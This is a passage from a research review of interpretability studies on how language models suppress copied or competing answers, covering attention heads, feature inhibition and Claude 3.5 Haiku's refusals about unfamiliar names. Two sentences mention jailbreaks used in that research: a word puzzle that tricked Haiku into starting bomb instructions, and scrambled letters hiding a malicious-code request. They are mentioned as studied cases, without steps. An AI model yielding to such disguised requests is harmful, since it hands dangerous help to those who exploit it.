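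Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", the relation heads add 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain", and there are no other candidates. "Italy" then has a logit of 4 and the other two have 2 each, so "Italy" gets 79% of the probability. With only the subject heads, "Italy" and "Rome" would tie at 47% each. "Italy" wins because both groups raise its logit, and nothing needs to suppress "Rome" or "Spain".

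Chughtai and colleagues call this pattern additive. Their definition requires that several components independently raise the correct answer's score, that they favour different sets of words, and that their sum is more reliable than any one of them. The definition covers only components that raise this score, so a model that recalls facts additively can also contain heads that suppress words.

This account also fits most of what happens in GPT-2 on the false "Redefine" prompts, if the heads that copy "Google" are treated as one more set of independent contributions. Head 10.7 is an exception. On the name task, it subtracted less once McDougall and colleagues had removed the name movers, whereas a component that acted independently of the others would have subtracted the same amount.

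The additive account also shows that comparing two words misses components that raise both equally. Chughtai and colleagues point out that work on the Mary and John sentences explains how the model predicts one name over the other, but not how it comes to predict a name at all. Similarly, components that raise all company names cancel out when "Apple" is compared with "Google", even if the model could not answer without them.

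### Two replications

Two groups repeated the "Redefine" experiments in 2025. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, first found a fault in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only facts that the model gets right without the false statement, but the true word was the model's top prediction for only 5,179 of GPT-2's 10,000 prompts and 9,137 of Pythia's.

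Dotsinski and colleagues still reproduced the main results after filtering the prompts properly. In both models, attention layers contributed most to the gap, a small number of late heads mattered most, and the heads that favoured the fact did so by lowering the score of the prompt's word. Multiplying the attention of heads 10.7 and 11.10 by 5 raised GPT-2's factual answers from 5% to 46%. They call this an ablation, although it strengthens the heads.

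Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) also reproduced the effect in both models in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*. For GPT-2, a factor of 10 worked slightly better than 5, while a factor of 100 left almost no factual answers. Multiplying the attention of random heads in the same layers by up to 10 barely changed the answers, so the effect depends on which heads are changed.

### Suppressing false statements or all copying

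Ortu and colleagues describe the heads as part of how the model recalls facts. If so, the heads should respond to false statements but not to true ones. Campregher and colleagues tested this by strengthening the same heads on prompts that contain the true word, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by".

The share of factual answers fell steadily as the researchers strengthened the heads by larger factors. It dropped below 90% in GPT-2 at a factor of 5, and below 70% in both GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B at a factor of 10. At that point, Pythia-6.9B mostly wrote "the" or "also" instead. The heads make a word the model is about to copy less likely, whether or not it is true. The results are strong evidence for this general copy suppression, though the researchers had made the heads much stronger than usual.

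Dotsinski and colleagues' counts point the same way. They rephrased the second sentence as a question, so that the prompt became "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The model can't continue this by repeating the first sentence word for word. GPT-2's answers, before and after they strengthened the two heads, were:

| GPT-2's answer | Repeated sentence, before | Repeated sentence, after | Question, before | Question, after |
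|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fact | 304 | 2,722 | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| The prompt's word | 5,794 | 3,177 | 2,171 | 175 |
| Something else | 0 | 199 | 0 | 1,403 |

The zeros appear because Dotsinski and colleagues kept only prompts where the model initially answered with one of the two words. With the question, the prompt's word lost 1,996 answers, but the fact gained only 593, and the rest went to other words. If the heads were recalling facts, the fact should have gained much more.

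With the repeated sentence, nearly all the lost answers did go to the fact. An unintended feature of the dataset helps explain this. Campregher and colleagues found that in 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the subject contains the true answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007 was developed by". When they multiplied the heads' attention by 10, GPT-2 gave the fact 71% of the time if the subject contained it, but only 23% if it didn't. In the second group, 45% of its answers were neither the fact nor the word supplied by the prompt.

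In many of these prompts, the competition may therefore be between two copied words. The model can copy "Microsoft" from the product's name or "Google" from the false statement, and once the heads have made "Google" less likely, the model can output "Microsoft" without recalling the fact. The problem is smaller in Pythia-6.9B, where only 29% of the prompts contain the answer. On the prompts that don't contain it, strengthening the heads raised the share of factual answers from about 30% to about 40%.

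### How much depends on the prompt

The question format alone raised GPT-2's factual answers from 5% to 50%, about as much as strengthening the heads did with the original prompts. Repeating a sentence word for word evidently encourages the model to copy. Campregher and colleagues saw the same effect when they changed only the first sentence, for example to "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." Factual answers rose from 4% to 22%, and to 77% when they also multiplied the heads' attention by 5. When both sentences followed the same unusual pattern ("Many people know iPhone. It was developed by"), GPT-2 almost never gave the fact until they multiplied the attention, which raised the rate to 30%.

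The first word of the prompt matters less. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with five alternatives, and the share of factual answers ranged from 1.9% for "Review" to 6.4% for "Assess". After they strengthened the heads, the share ranged from 31% for "Review" to 50% for "Validate".

Subject matter has a larger effect. More than half of the prompts for GPT-2 are about cars or computers, where product names tend to begin with the maker's name. When Dotsinski and colleagues strengthened the two heads, the model predicted the fact more often than the prompt's word in only three categories: cars, computers, and internet and telecoms. They repeated the test on MQuAKE, a dataset with more questions about entertainment, sport and government, and the effect was even weaker. This result is tentative because only 228 prompts remained after filtering.

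The heads may still be suppressing the prompt's word for other subjects, where the effect is weaker. If the subject doesn't contain the answer, the fact has less support, so the prompt's word may still win despite the suppression. Determining whether the suppression has stopped or the fact just has less support requires looking at what the heads write.

Campregher and colleagues measured each head's contribution to the gap between the two words for different kinds of answer. In GPT-2, the effect of each of the most influential heads varied in strength but not in direction. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads mattered for certain kinds of answer and hardly at all for others. Head 20.18, which contributed most to the factual answer overall, had little influence when the answer was an organisation.

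Head 24.5 favoured the prompt's word when the answer was a place and the stored fact when the answer was a language. Its contribution varied across prompts with a standard deviation of 0.78 but averaged only 0.03, so ranking heads by their average contribution would have missed it.

The two heads in GPT-2 suppress copying in general, while in Pythia-6.9B the heads involved depend more on the kind of answer. Campregher and colleagues suggest that larger models have more specialised heads, but they compared only two models from different families, so the difference may have other causes.

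### Llama 3.1 8B

Dotsinski and colleagues also ran the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a more recent model from Meta. They could again read the prompt's word at its own position and the fact at the end of the relation, and the model usually predicted the prompt's word over the fact.

The small set of decisive heads did not reappear. One head, 27.20, contributed heavily to the prompt's word, but support for the fact was spread over many heads. Neither switching off 27.20 nor multiplying the attention of the two strongest fact-supporting heads by 5 had much effect, and factual answers rose only from 15% to 22%. The layers also behaved differently, with attention and MLP layers contributing very little until about layer 23 of 32 and roughly half of both words' final logits coming from the last layer.

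Dotsinski and colleagues suggest that Llama may spread the computation over more heads, or that reading logits from intermediate layers may miss the heads that matter. Self-repair is another possibility, since other heads may copy the prompt's word when head 27.20 is turned off. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Pythia-6.9B is nearly as large and has heads that respond strongly to the same intervention. For now, the evidence that a few heads can change which answer the model gives comes from older models.

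### Forbidding the true answer

The experiments so far put a wrong answer in the prompt, whereas Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, told the model not to say the right one. They instructed Llama-2-7b-chat to answer truthfully in a single word, but never to say a particular word, and asked it to complete statements such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The forbidden word was either the right answer, "California", or an irrelevant word such as "Florida". Forbidding the right answer reduced its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with forbidding a wrong one.

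To find out which components were responsible, they divided the final residual stream into 1,057 parts: the starting vector, the outputs of 1,024 attention heads and the outputs of 32 MLP layers. They took one part at a time from the run that forbade "California" and put it into the run that forbade "Florida":

importance = log-odds of "California" with that part replaced − log-odds without the replacement

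They averaged this over many pairs of prompts and ranked the parts. Replacing the top 35 together (28 attention heads and 7 MLP layers) reduced the odds of the right answer as much as replacing all 1,057. The number was similar in the larger versions of Llama 2, with 36 parts in the 13-billion-parameter model and 34 in the 70-billion-parameter one.

Responsibility for the thousandfold reduction in the odds of the right answer was much less concentrated than in GPT-2. The most important head, 18.9, reduced the odds by a factor of about 2.3, so most of the reduction came from other components. Like direct logit attribution, the method doesn't measure a component's effects on later components, so earlier components may have determined what the 35 parts write.

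A fall in the odds of "California" could mean that the heads lower its logit or raise the logits of other words. *Forbidden Facts* therefore gives each head a suppression score, which measures how much more the head lowers the logit of the token it attends to than the logits of other tokens. More negative scores mean stronger suppression. On average, the ten most important heads suppress the forbidden word directly. Their mean score was −1.22, compared with 0.12 for the other heads, and they directed 19.6% of their attention to the forbidden word, compared with 0.9% for the others.

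The heads attended to the forbidden word more when it was the right answer, so their attention doesn't depend only on the instruction. It also seems to depend on what the model is predicting, as it does in copy suppression.

Individual heads varied widely around these averages. Head 18.9 gave 57% of its attention to the forbidden word, while head 31.27, which ranked about eleventh, gave it 0.04%. Another head had a stronger suppression score than 31.27 and attended to the word more, but made almost no difference to the answer. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain what determines where even one of the suppressing heads attends.

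A change to the prompt can make the heads suppress the wrong word. Head 27.29 tends to attend to "California" even when another word is forbidden. With "floor" forbidden, the model answered the question about the Golden Gate Bridge correctly with a probability of 96.3%. Changing the instructions to describe the model as an assistant "from California" lowered that probability to 17.7% and made "San Francisco" the most likely answer.

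That prompt doesn't forbid the right answer, so the mistake comes largely from misplaced suppression. Restoring only the top suppressing head's output to its value without the added words raised "California" to 37.3% and made it the most likely answer again. Wang and colleagues designed the prompt by hand to exploit a weakness they had already found, so the result shows that suppression can cause an error, but not how often it does on ordinary prompts.

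### Heads that serve both sources

Li, Chen and Tong (2025) argue in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* that the most influential attention heads often promote both the stored fact and the answer given in the prompt. A common hypothesis in research on such conflicts is that different heads promote each. The paper calls this dual role a "superposition" of memory and context, which is a different idea from storing features in overlapping directions.

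They compared three kinds of prompt about capitals in Gemma-2b. The first contained no false statement, the second contained a single false sentence, and the third contained a whole paragraph of persuasive but false evidence. They then set the outputs of individual heads to zero and measured how the probability of the prompt's false answer changed. These are the four heads whose removal raised it most in the single-sentence prompts:

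| Head removed | Change with one false sentence | Change with a persuasive paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Removing head 9.3 or 13.5 made the false answer more likely in one setting and less likely in the other. Removing almost any whole layer also had opposite effects, making the true answer less likely on prompts without a false statement and more likely on prompts with a persuasive paragraph.

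At least part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation than changes of role. Removing a component often lowers the probability of whichever answer is winning. The true answer wins when the prompt contains no false statement, so removal makes it less likely. When a persuasive paragraph makes the false answer win, removal lowers that answer's probability and leaves more for the true one. In one of Li and colleagues' tests with such paragraphs, the true answer started at a probability of 0.03, so it had almost no room to fall. Measuring each head's direct contribution to both answers' logits would avoid this problem.

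Li and colleagues also found that the effects of removing heads don't add up. Removing the single most helpful head raised the probability of the true answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. They think that changing early heads alters the input to later heads, and so changes what those heads do. If the heads acted independently, their effects on the logits would add up, apart from normalisation. However, these figures are probabilities, which need not add up even when effects on the logits do, and removing ten heads may simply damage the model.

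Their method, JuICE, works around both problems. It selects only heads whose effect has the same sign in every kind of conflict. It then runs the model once to record those heads' normal outputs, and again with scaled copies of those outputs added. JuICE outperformed the other methods in most of their tests, across six models and eleven datasets. Its success also limits the claim about double roles, because the method depends on finding some heads whose role is stable.

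*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) concludes from Li and colleagues' results that Yu and colleagues' division of heads into memory and context heads doesn't generalise well, and that changing one head may not steer a model reliably. The failure of Yu and colleagues' own memory head on CounterFact supports this. So does head 24.5 in Pythia-6.9B, which switches which of the two answers it promotes. This switch is less likely to be the result of damage, because Campregher and colleagues measured the head's direct contribution in an intact model.

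Some of this literature uses "suppression" more loosely. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) applies it to the finding that models often abandon an answer they know when the prompt contains any context, even irrelevant text. It cites Cheng and colleagues, who saw this in over 60% of cases across six models. The change of answer could come from suppression in the strict sense, opposing votes or attention moving elsewhere. *Three Regimes* cites heads that fail to retain the context and MLP layers that overwrite it with stored knowledge. Both mechanisms would make the stored answer more likely, so they don't explain why the model abandons it.

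Whether one head serves both the stored fact and the prompt depends partly on what counts as a role. Chughtai and colleagues describe mixed heads, which read from two positions at once and write a separate contribution from each. In a conflict, such a head could read "Warsaw" from the position of "Poland" and copy "London" from the false statement. Its total effect would then change sign as its attention moved between the two positions, even though its weights did the same thing each time. Splitting the head's output by the position it reads would show whether this happens. Splitting the output into features would give more detail, since a single head can carry many features that may support different answers.

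## Attribution graphs of one feature inhibiting another

Attribution graphs trace how the features active on a single prompt strengthen or weaken one another and affect the model's next word. They show more detail than experiments on whole attention heads. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic described how to build them, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. The paper's account of how Haiku declines to answer questions about unfamiliar people is a clear example of some features inhibiting others.

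### How to build a graph

The first step is to train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the MLP layers will output instead of reconstructing its own input. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. If x is the stream at a layer, then

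feature activations at that layer = JumpReLU(Wx)

where W holds the encoder's weights and JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output at a layer is the sum of what all features up to that layer write there. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token.

Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model", which on its own only roughly matches the original. In an 18-layer research model, the replacement model with the largest transcoder chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. This test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence.

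To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model. They add the difference between each real MLP output and the predicted one as a constant, called an error node. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because of these corrections.

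The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold, so the effect of one feature on another's input is linear:

edge from s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of the source feature, and wₛₜ is how much the target's input changes per unit of that activation. The weight sums the effects of every route from s to t through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, except routes through other features, which have their own edges. Tokens and error nodes can also be sources, and the logits of likely next words can be targets. The edges into a feature add up to its input.

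Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They first make all the edges positive by dropping the minus signs (or set the negative edges to zero), scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one, and put them in a matrix A. The influence of every node on every other node, over paths of any length, is then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning the nodes with the least influence on the output typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. If the researchers set negative edges to zero, pruning removes any feature that only inhibits other features, because its influence score is zero.

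Researchers then label the remaining features from the texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand. Finally, they test the graph in the original model by changing a group's activation, often to the negative of its normal value, and checking whether other groups and the output respond as the graph predicts.

### What a negative edge means

A negative edge means that the source lowers the target's input on the prompt being analyzed. The target can be a word. For example, when the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features about basketball have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". In Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues often saw late features that become active just before a likely word and lower that word's logit. One of them lowers the logit of "Austin" on a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They suspect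 that these features regulate the model's confidence, which would resemble the effect of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, but they are unsure of the features' exact role.

If the target is another feature, a negative edge could reflect learned suppression or interference. Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for connections that hold across many prompts. In the 18-layer model, many of the strongest weights of a feature for saying the name of a game led to features with no clear relation to games. To filter out such accidents, they rescaled each weight by how strongly the two features are active together:

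adjusted weight = weight × E[aₛaₜ] / E[aₜ]

where E is the average over many texts. The adjustment removes connections between features that never occur together, such as those for contracts and recipes in the earlier example. Unfortunately, it also removes perfect suppression. If s switches t off every time s is active, the product aₛaₜ is always zero, and so is the adjusted weight. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that filtering by co-occurrence will miss important inhibitory connections.

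A related problem is that a fully suppressed feature has no node in the graph of a single prompt. Researchers can get around this by finding a similar prompt on which the feature is active and then adding the feature to the first graph by hand. Lindsey and colleagues did this with known and unknown names.

### Known and unknown names in Haiku

When Haiku continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it writes "Pickleball". It has no information about anyone of that name, but training on text prediction encourages it to guess. When a user asks the chat assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologises and says that it can't find a record of him. When asked about Michael Jordan, it answers "Basketball".

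On the Batkin question, features about sports raise the logits of sports, while a group of "can't answer" features raises the logit of the apology's first word. The second effect is stronger, so Haiku apologizes. No inhibition between features is needed to explain this. The "can't answer" features receive positive input from features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, and more from "unknown name" features, which respond to the tokens of the name and to a general feature for first names. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku declines by default and treats a name as unfamiliar unless something indicates otherwise.

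On the Jordan question, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features through negative edges. As a result, every "can't answer" feature is off or weaker than it is on the Batkin question.

A second pair of prompts asked for a paper by a named AI researcher. Haiku declined to name one by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study. For Andrej Karpathy, who is much better known, it gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The steering experiments had these results:

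| Question | Features changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | "Known answer" and "known entity" raised | Names a seemingly random sport, including chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Known answer" lowered | Sometimes answers with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Unknown name" raised | Still doesn't refuse |
| A paper by Josh Batson | "Known answer" raised | Invents an answer, with a stronger effect at higher settings |
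| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | "Known answer" and "known entity" lowered strongly | Eventually refuses |

Most of their other tests on the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features also came out as predicted. The third row is the exception, possibly because the "known answer" features were still inhibiting the "can't answer" features directly, and the extra input from "unknown name" was too small to overcome that. Lindsey and colleagues also needed steering strengths that were high compared with the features' normal activations. They take both results as signs that they have found only part of the mechanism.

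### How a familiar name leads to an invented answer

On the Karpathy question, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were active more weakly, but still inhibited the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features. Haiku evidently recognised Karpathy's name, which was enough to prevent a refusal even though it couldn't name one of his papers.

Weak recognition can be enough. For example, suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1, the features for a chat conversation always contribute 3, and the "unknown name" features contribute 2 when active.

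| Name | Chat conversation | Unknown name | Known answer and entity | Total | "Can't answer" feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | On |
| Jordan | 3 | 0 | −5 | −2 | Off |
| Karpathy | 3 | 0 | −2.5 | 0.5 | Off |

Karpathy's name inhibits the feature only half as much as Jordan's, but the feature's total input is still below the threshold, so its activation is zero in both cases and it doesn't promote the apology. Features related to deep learning then promote a plausible title, and nothing in this circuit checks whether Karpathy wrote the paper.

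The inhibition depends on whether the name is familiar, and familiarity is a good but imperfect predictor of whether the model can supply the fact. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects deeper knowledge of what the model knows or only a plausible guess based on the name.

This account explains why Haiku gives an answer at all. The false title outcompetes a refusal, and a correct title need not have been active. This kind of error therefore differs from the staged conflicts, where the model had both answers available.

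### Did training put the inhibition there?

In the toy models, features that never occurred together sometimes had large negative weights between them by accident. "Known answer" and "can't answer" features presumably rarely occur together, so raising the "known answer" features on the Batkin question might switch off the "can't answer" features through an accidental connection.

The tests on Jordan and Karpathy are better evidence, because the "known answer" features are active on those questions in normal operation. But Lindsey and colleagues usually inhibit features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original activation, which does more than remove their effect. In the Karpathy row above, setting the "known" features to zero would raise the total to 3, while reversing their sign would raise it to 5.5. With a higher threshold, reversing the sign might cause a refusal when setting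 the features to zero would not. Setting them to exactly zero would show how much they contribute on the real prompt.

Learned suppression is still the more likely explanation, because the connections run between whole groups of features with matching meanings and have the sign the task requires. Developers also train chat models to decline when they don't know an answer, so both the default and the exception were useful to Haiku in training. The deletion test could settle the matter. If removing only the negative connections made Haiku start refusing questions about famous people, that would show the connections have a function.

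### The same features in Gemma and Llama

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found features for known and unknown names in other models, using sparse autoencoders. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each SAE feature, they then computed

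separation = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

and the reverse for features that detect unknown entities. They picked the features that separated the two groups best across all four types, judged by each feature's worst type. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the non-existent film "20 Angry Men". The features that separated the groups best were in the middle layers. They found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B.

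Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, which Google had not yet trained to act as an assistant, but steering with them also worked in the chat version. On 100 questions about unknown entities, raising the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every time. Raising the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly, and in one example it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The researchers also edited the model's weights so that no component could write in the direction of the unknown-entity feature, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

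This is good independent evidence that models have features for whether they recognise a name, and that these features affect refusals. It is weaker evidence for the inhibition in Haiku, because the main experiments measured refusals and attention and did not test whether the known-entity feature lowers the activation of the unknown-entity feature.

Raising the unknown-entity feature made Gemma refuse a question about a well-known player, but raising the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan. The difference could come from the models, the choice of features or the steering strength. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream, which is far outside the normal range.

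They found a second effect of the unknown-entity feature. In the smaller Gemma model, attention heads such as 18.5 and 20.3 read facts from the position of a name and move them to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature at a known name's position reduced this attention, and adding the known-entity feature increased it. A change in the residual stream's length can't explain both effects, since both additions were large and had opposite results. The unknown-entity feature therefore seems to suppress an attention score, which makes it harder for the model to retrieve a fact about the name.

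An attribution graph would miss this effect because it holds attention fixed. On the Jordan question, features for known names might also help by directing attention to "Jordan", but the graph would show only the information that the attention heads moved from that word.

### Splitting attention scores into feature pairs

Holding attention fixed can change the result of a steering test. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues used a word puzzle to trick Haiku into starting to explain how to make a bomb. At the end of its first sentence, the model stopped and wrote "However, I cannot". In the graph, features for the start of a new sentence helped make "However" more likely, while one group of refusal features made it less likely and favoured a direct refusal beginning with "I".

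The researchers then set the new-sentence features to zero. With attention fixed, Haiku mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. When they let attention respond to the change, Haiku kept complying with the request. The new-sentence features evidently affect the refusal mainly by changing attention, an effect the graph doesn't show.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap a few months later. A head's queries and keys are both linear functions of the residual stream. If SAEs describe the stream at the two positions as sums of features, the attention score therefore becomes a sum over pairs:

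score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ (dᵢ · W_QK dⱼ) + terms for the biases and errors

Here i runs over the features at the query position and j over those at the key position. Each a is an activation, each d is a feature's direction, and W_QK combines the head's query and key maps. A positive term makes the head attend more to the key position, and a negative term makes it attend less.

Kamath and colleagues also measured how much each attention head contributes to an edge in the graph. This was impractical with the original transcoders, because two features can be many layers apart and the number of routes through different heads grows exponentially with the distance. They therefore used SAE features at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer. But the effects of features through MLP layers are then no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for small changes to the prompt studied.

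In the clearest example of opposite signs, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Similar features at "banana" supply the input for both judgements, so the original kind of graph doesn't explain the difference. But "concordance" heads carry the input when the colour fits, and "discordance" heads carry it when the colour doesn't.

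| Feature pair | Effect on the concordance heads' score | Effect on the discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|
| "Yellow" and "banana" | Positive | Negative |
| "Red" and "banana" | Negative | Positive |

To test this, the researchers took the question with "yellow" and changed only what these heads read at the colour's position, lowering a "yellow" feature and raising a "red" one. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No" even at moderate strengths. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind also changed the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" with concordance heads required larger changes than turning "Yes" into "No" with discordance heads. Several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of the statement, so one failed check is enough for a "No".

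The same heads appear to check sums, so the inhibition doesn't seem specific to bananas. For "18+5=23?", Haiku has features at "23" for numbers separated by intervals of 5. These features interact positively with "5" in the concordance heads and negatively in the discordance heads, and the signs reverse if "6" replaces "5".

A negative pair lowers a position's score, but the position's share of the attention also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Suppose a head gives "banana" a score of 2 and the only other token a score of 0. After the softmax, "banana" gets 88% of the attention. If a negative pair subtracts 3 from its score, its share falls to 27%. Its share also falls to 27% if the other token's score rises by 3, with no negative pair involved. Kamath and colleagues can list the pairs at every position, but they don't yet have an automatic way to find which inhibitory effects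 matter.

Other heads can also compensate when researchers remove an important pair. In a sentence that repeats the name "Aunt Sally", heads use a feature for the names of aunts and uncles to find "Sally" and copy it. To stop this, Kamath and colleagues had to change what about 3–10% of the model's heads read. They needed to change fewer than half as many when they held the attention of all the other heads constant. This suggests that heads that don't normally attend to "Sally" start to after the intervention, as in the earlier examples of self-repair.

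### How closely the graphs match the model

The corrected replacement model always gives the right output, so its output is no evidence that the graph describes the real computation. Ameisen and colleagues instead measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. In one representative graph from the 18-layer model, features and tokens accounted for 80% of the input to the nodes, weighted by each node's influence. But only 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt. The rest started at error nodes, which have no inputs, so their causes can't be traced.

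Unusual prompts make this worse. When a user asked Haiku for malicious code and disguised the request with scrambled letters, almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes. Features related to refusal were active later in the prompt, but the graph couldn't show what activated them. Error nodes could hide an inhibiting feature in the same way.

Even when the transcoder reproduces an MLP layer's output accurately, it may compute that output differently than the layer does. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer shows a path of seven steps through features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder's graph reduces those steps to features at the first layer. This graph is easier to read, but it omits the way features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other. If the original model uses that reinforcement, the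 simpler graph misrepresents the model.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested whether changes to the replacement model have the same effects as changes to the original. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The mismatch grew over later layers, especially in the size of the effects. They suspect this is because the replacement model doesn't update its normalisation divisors. A short inhibitory connection is therefore more trustworthy than a long chain of them.

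They also ablated features and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effect on later features and the influence predicted by the graph. This correlation shows that the graphs are useful for finding which features affect each other, but it is less informative about inhibition, because the influence score ignores whether an edge is positive or negative.

Some steering tests are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers usually hold MLP outputs at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so that the change can't spread through other features before then. Lindsey and colleagues point out that this guarantees that features before that layer respond as the graph predicts. The team gives more weight to changes in what the model writes. By that standard, the refusals and invented sports are better evidence than changes in the activations of "can't answer" features.

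Like an SAE, the transcoder can also split one concept across many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Different features in the "can't answer" group may likewise be active on different questions, so a connection that inhibits one of them may not affect the others. Grouping features by hand reduces the problem but relies on the researchers' judgement.

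Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as successes and a biased sample, and say the mechanisms in them are a small fraction of what the model does. They argue that a graph is a source of hypotheses, which experiments on the original model can test, and that each case needs to show only that a mechanism exists. This argument is reasonable for the inhibition of "can't answer" features, but it doesn't show how often such inhibition decides an answer, since prompts that produce unreadable graphs may work differently.

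Ameisen and colleagues suggest finding more cases by looking for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from being active. This search would find a feature suppressed by a single inhibitor without requiring researchers to guess the inhibitor. Because it ablates only one feature at a time, it would still miss a feature with two inhibitors that can each suppress it alone.

### Competition for a limited workspace

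Concepts would compete in a different way if a model could keep only a few of them available for reasoning at once. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) proposes that something like this happens in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, in which information competes to enter a shared system with limited capacity that the rest of the brain can access.

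To find such a workspace, they look for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later in the text. For each layer, they compute

J = E[∂h_final/∂h]

where h is the residual stream at that layer, h_final is the stream after the last layer, and E is an average over positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J by the unembedding gives one direction for every word in the vocabulary. They report that only a small number of these directions are strongly active at a time.

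*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues, describes two tests for competition. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. In the first test, the model read ambiguous evidence. Its early layers represented the ambiguity, but the workspace in later layers quickly settled on one possibility. In the second, the model had to keep representing a concept while doing arithmetic, and its performance became moderately worse.

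The workspace held about 25 active concepts, though many were different aspects of the same thing. Later analysis estimated about six distinct ideas across the layers, with one or two in each layer. Dehaene and colleagues see signs of limited capacity but say that "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the brain's workspace, "remains to be fully demonstrated" in the model. Gurnee and colleagues claim only "some degree of competition".

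Neither test shows that one concept suppresses another. One interpretation could win out in later layers because more evidence for it accumulates, and a second task could interfere with arithmetic by drawing attention away from the numbers. Probabilities computed with these directions wouldn't show suppression either, because raising one word's score in the final softmax lowers every other word's probability, even if the other scores stay the same. A more direct test would add one concept's direction at a normal strength, hold the normalisation divisors fixed, and measure whether the other concepts' unnormalised readings fall in later layers.

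## Correlations between features across many prompts

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. An easier way to look for competition is to run a model on many prompts and find pairs of SAE features whose activations are negatively correlated. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, calls such pairs rivals and argues that they compete when the model is uncertain about an answer. Harshavardhan, an independent researcher, studied only the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B.

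### The Feature Rivalry study

The questions come from PopQA, a dataset that *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) built by putting facts into 16 templates, such as "Who was the composer of" followed by a title. Harshavardhan sampled 20 answers to each of 2,000 questions and measured the entropy of the first word, scaled so that 0 means the same word every time and 1 means 20 different words. The study compares 200 questions whose entropy was above 0.7 with 200 whose entropy was below 0.5.

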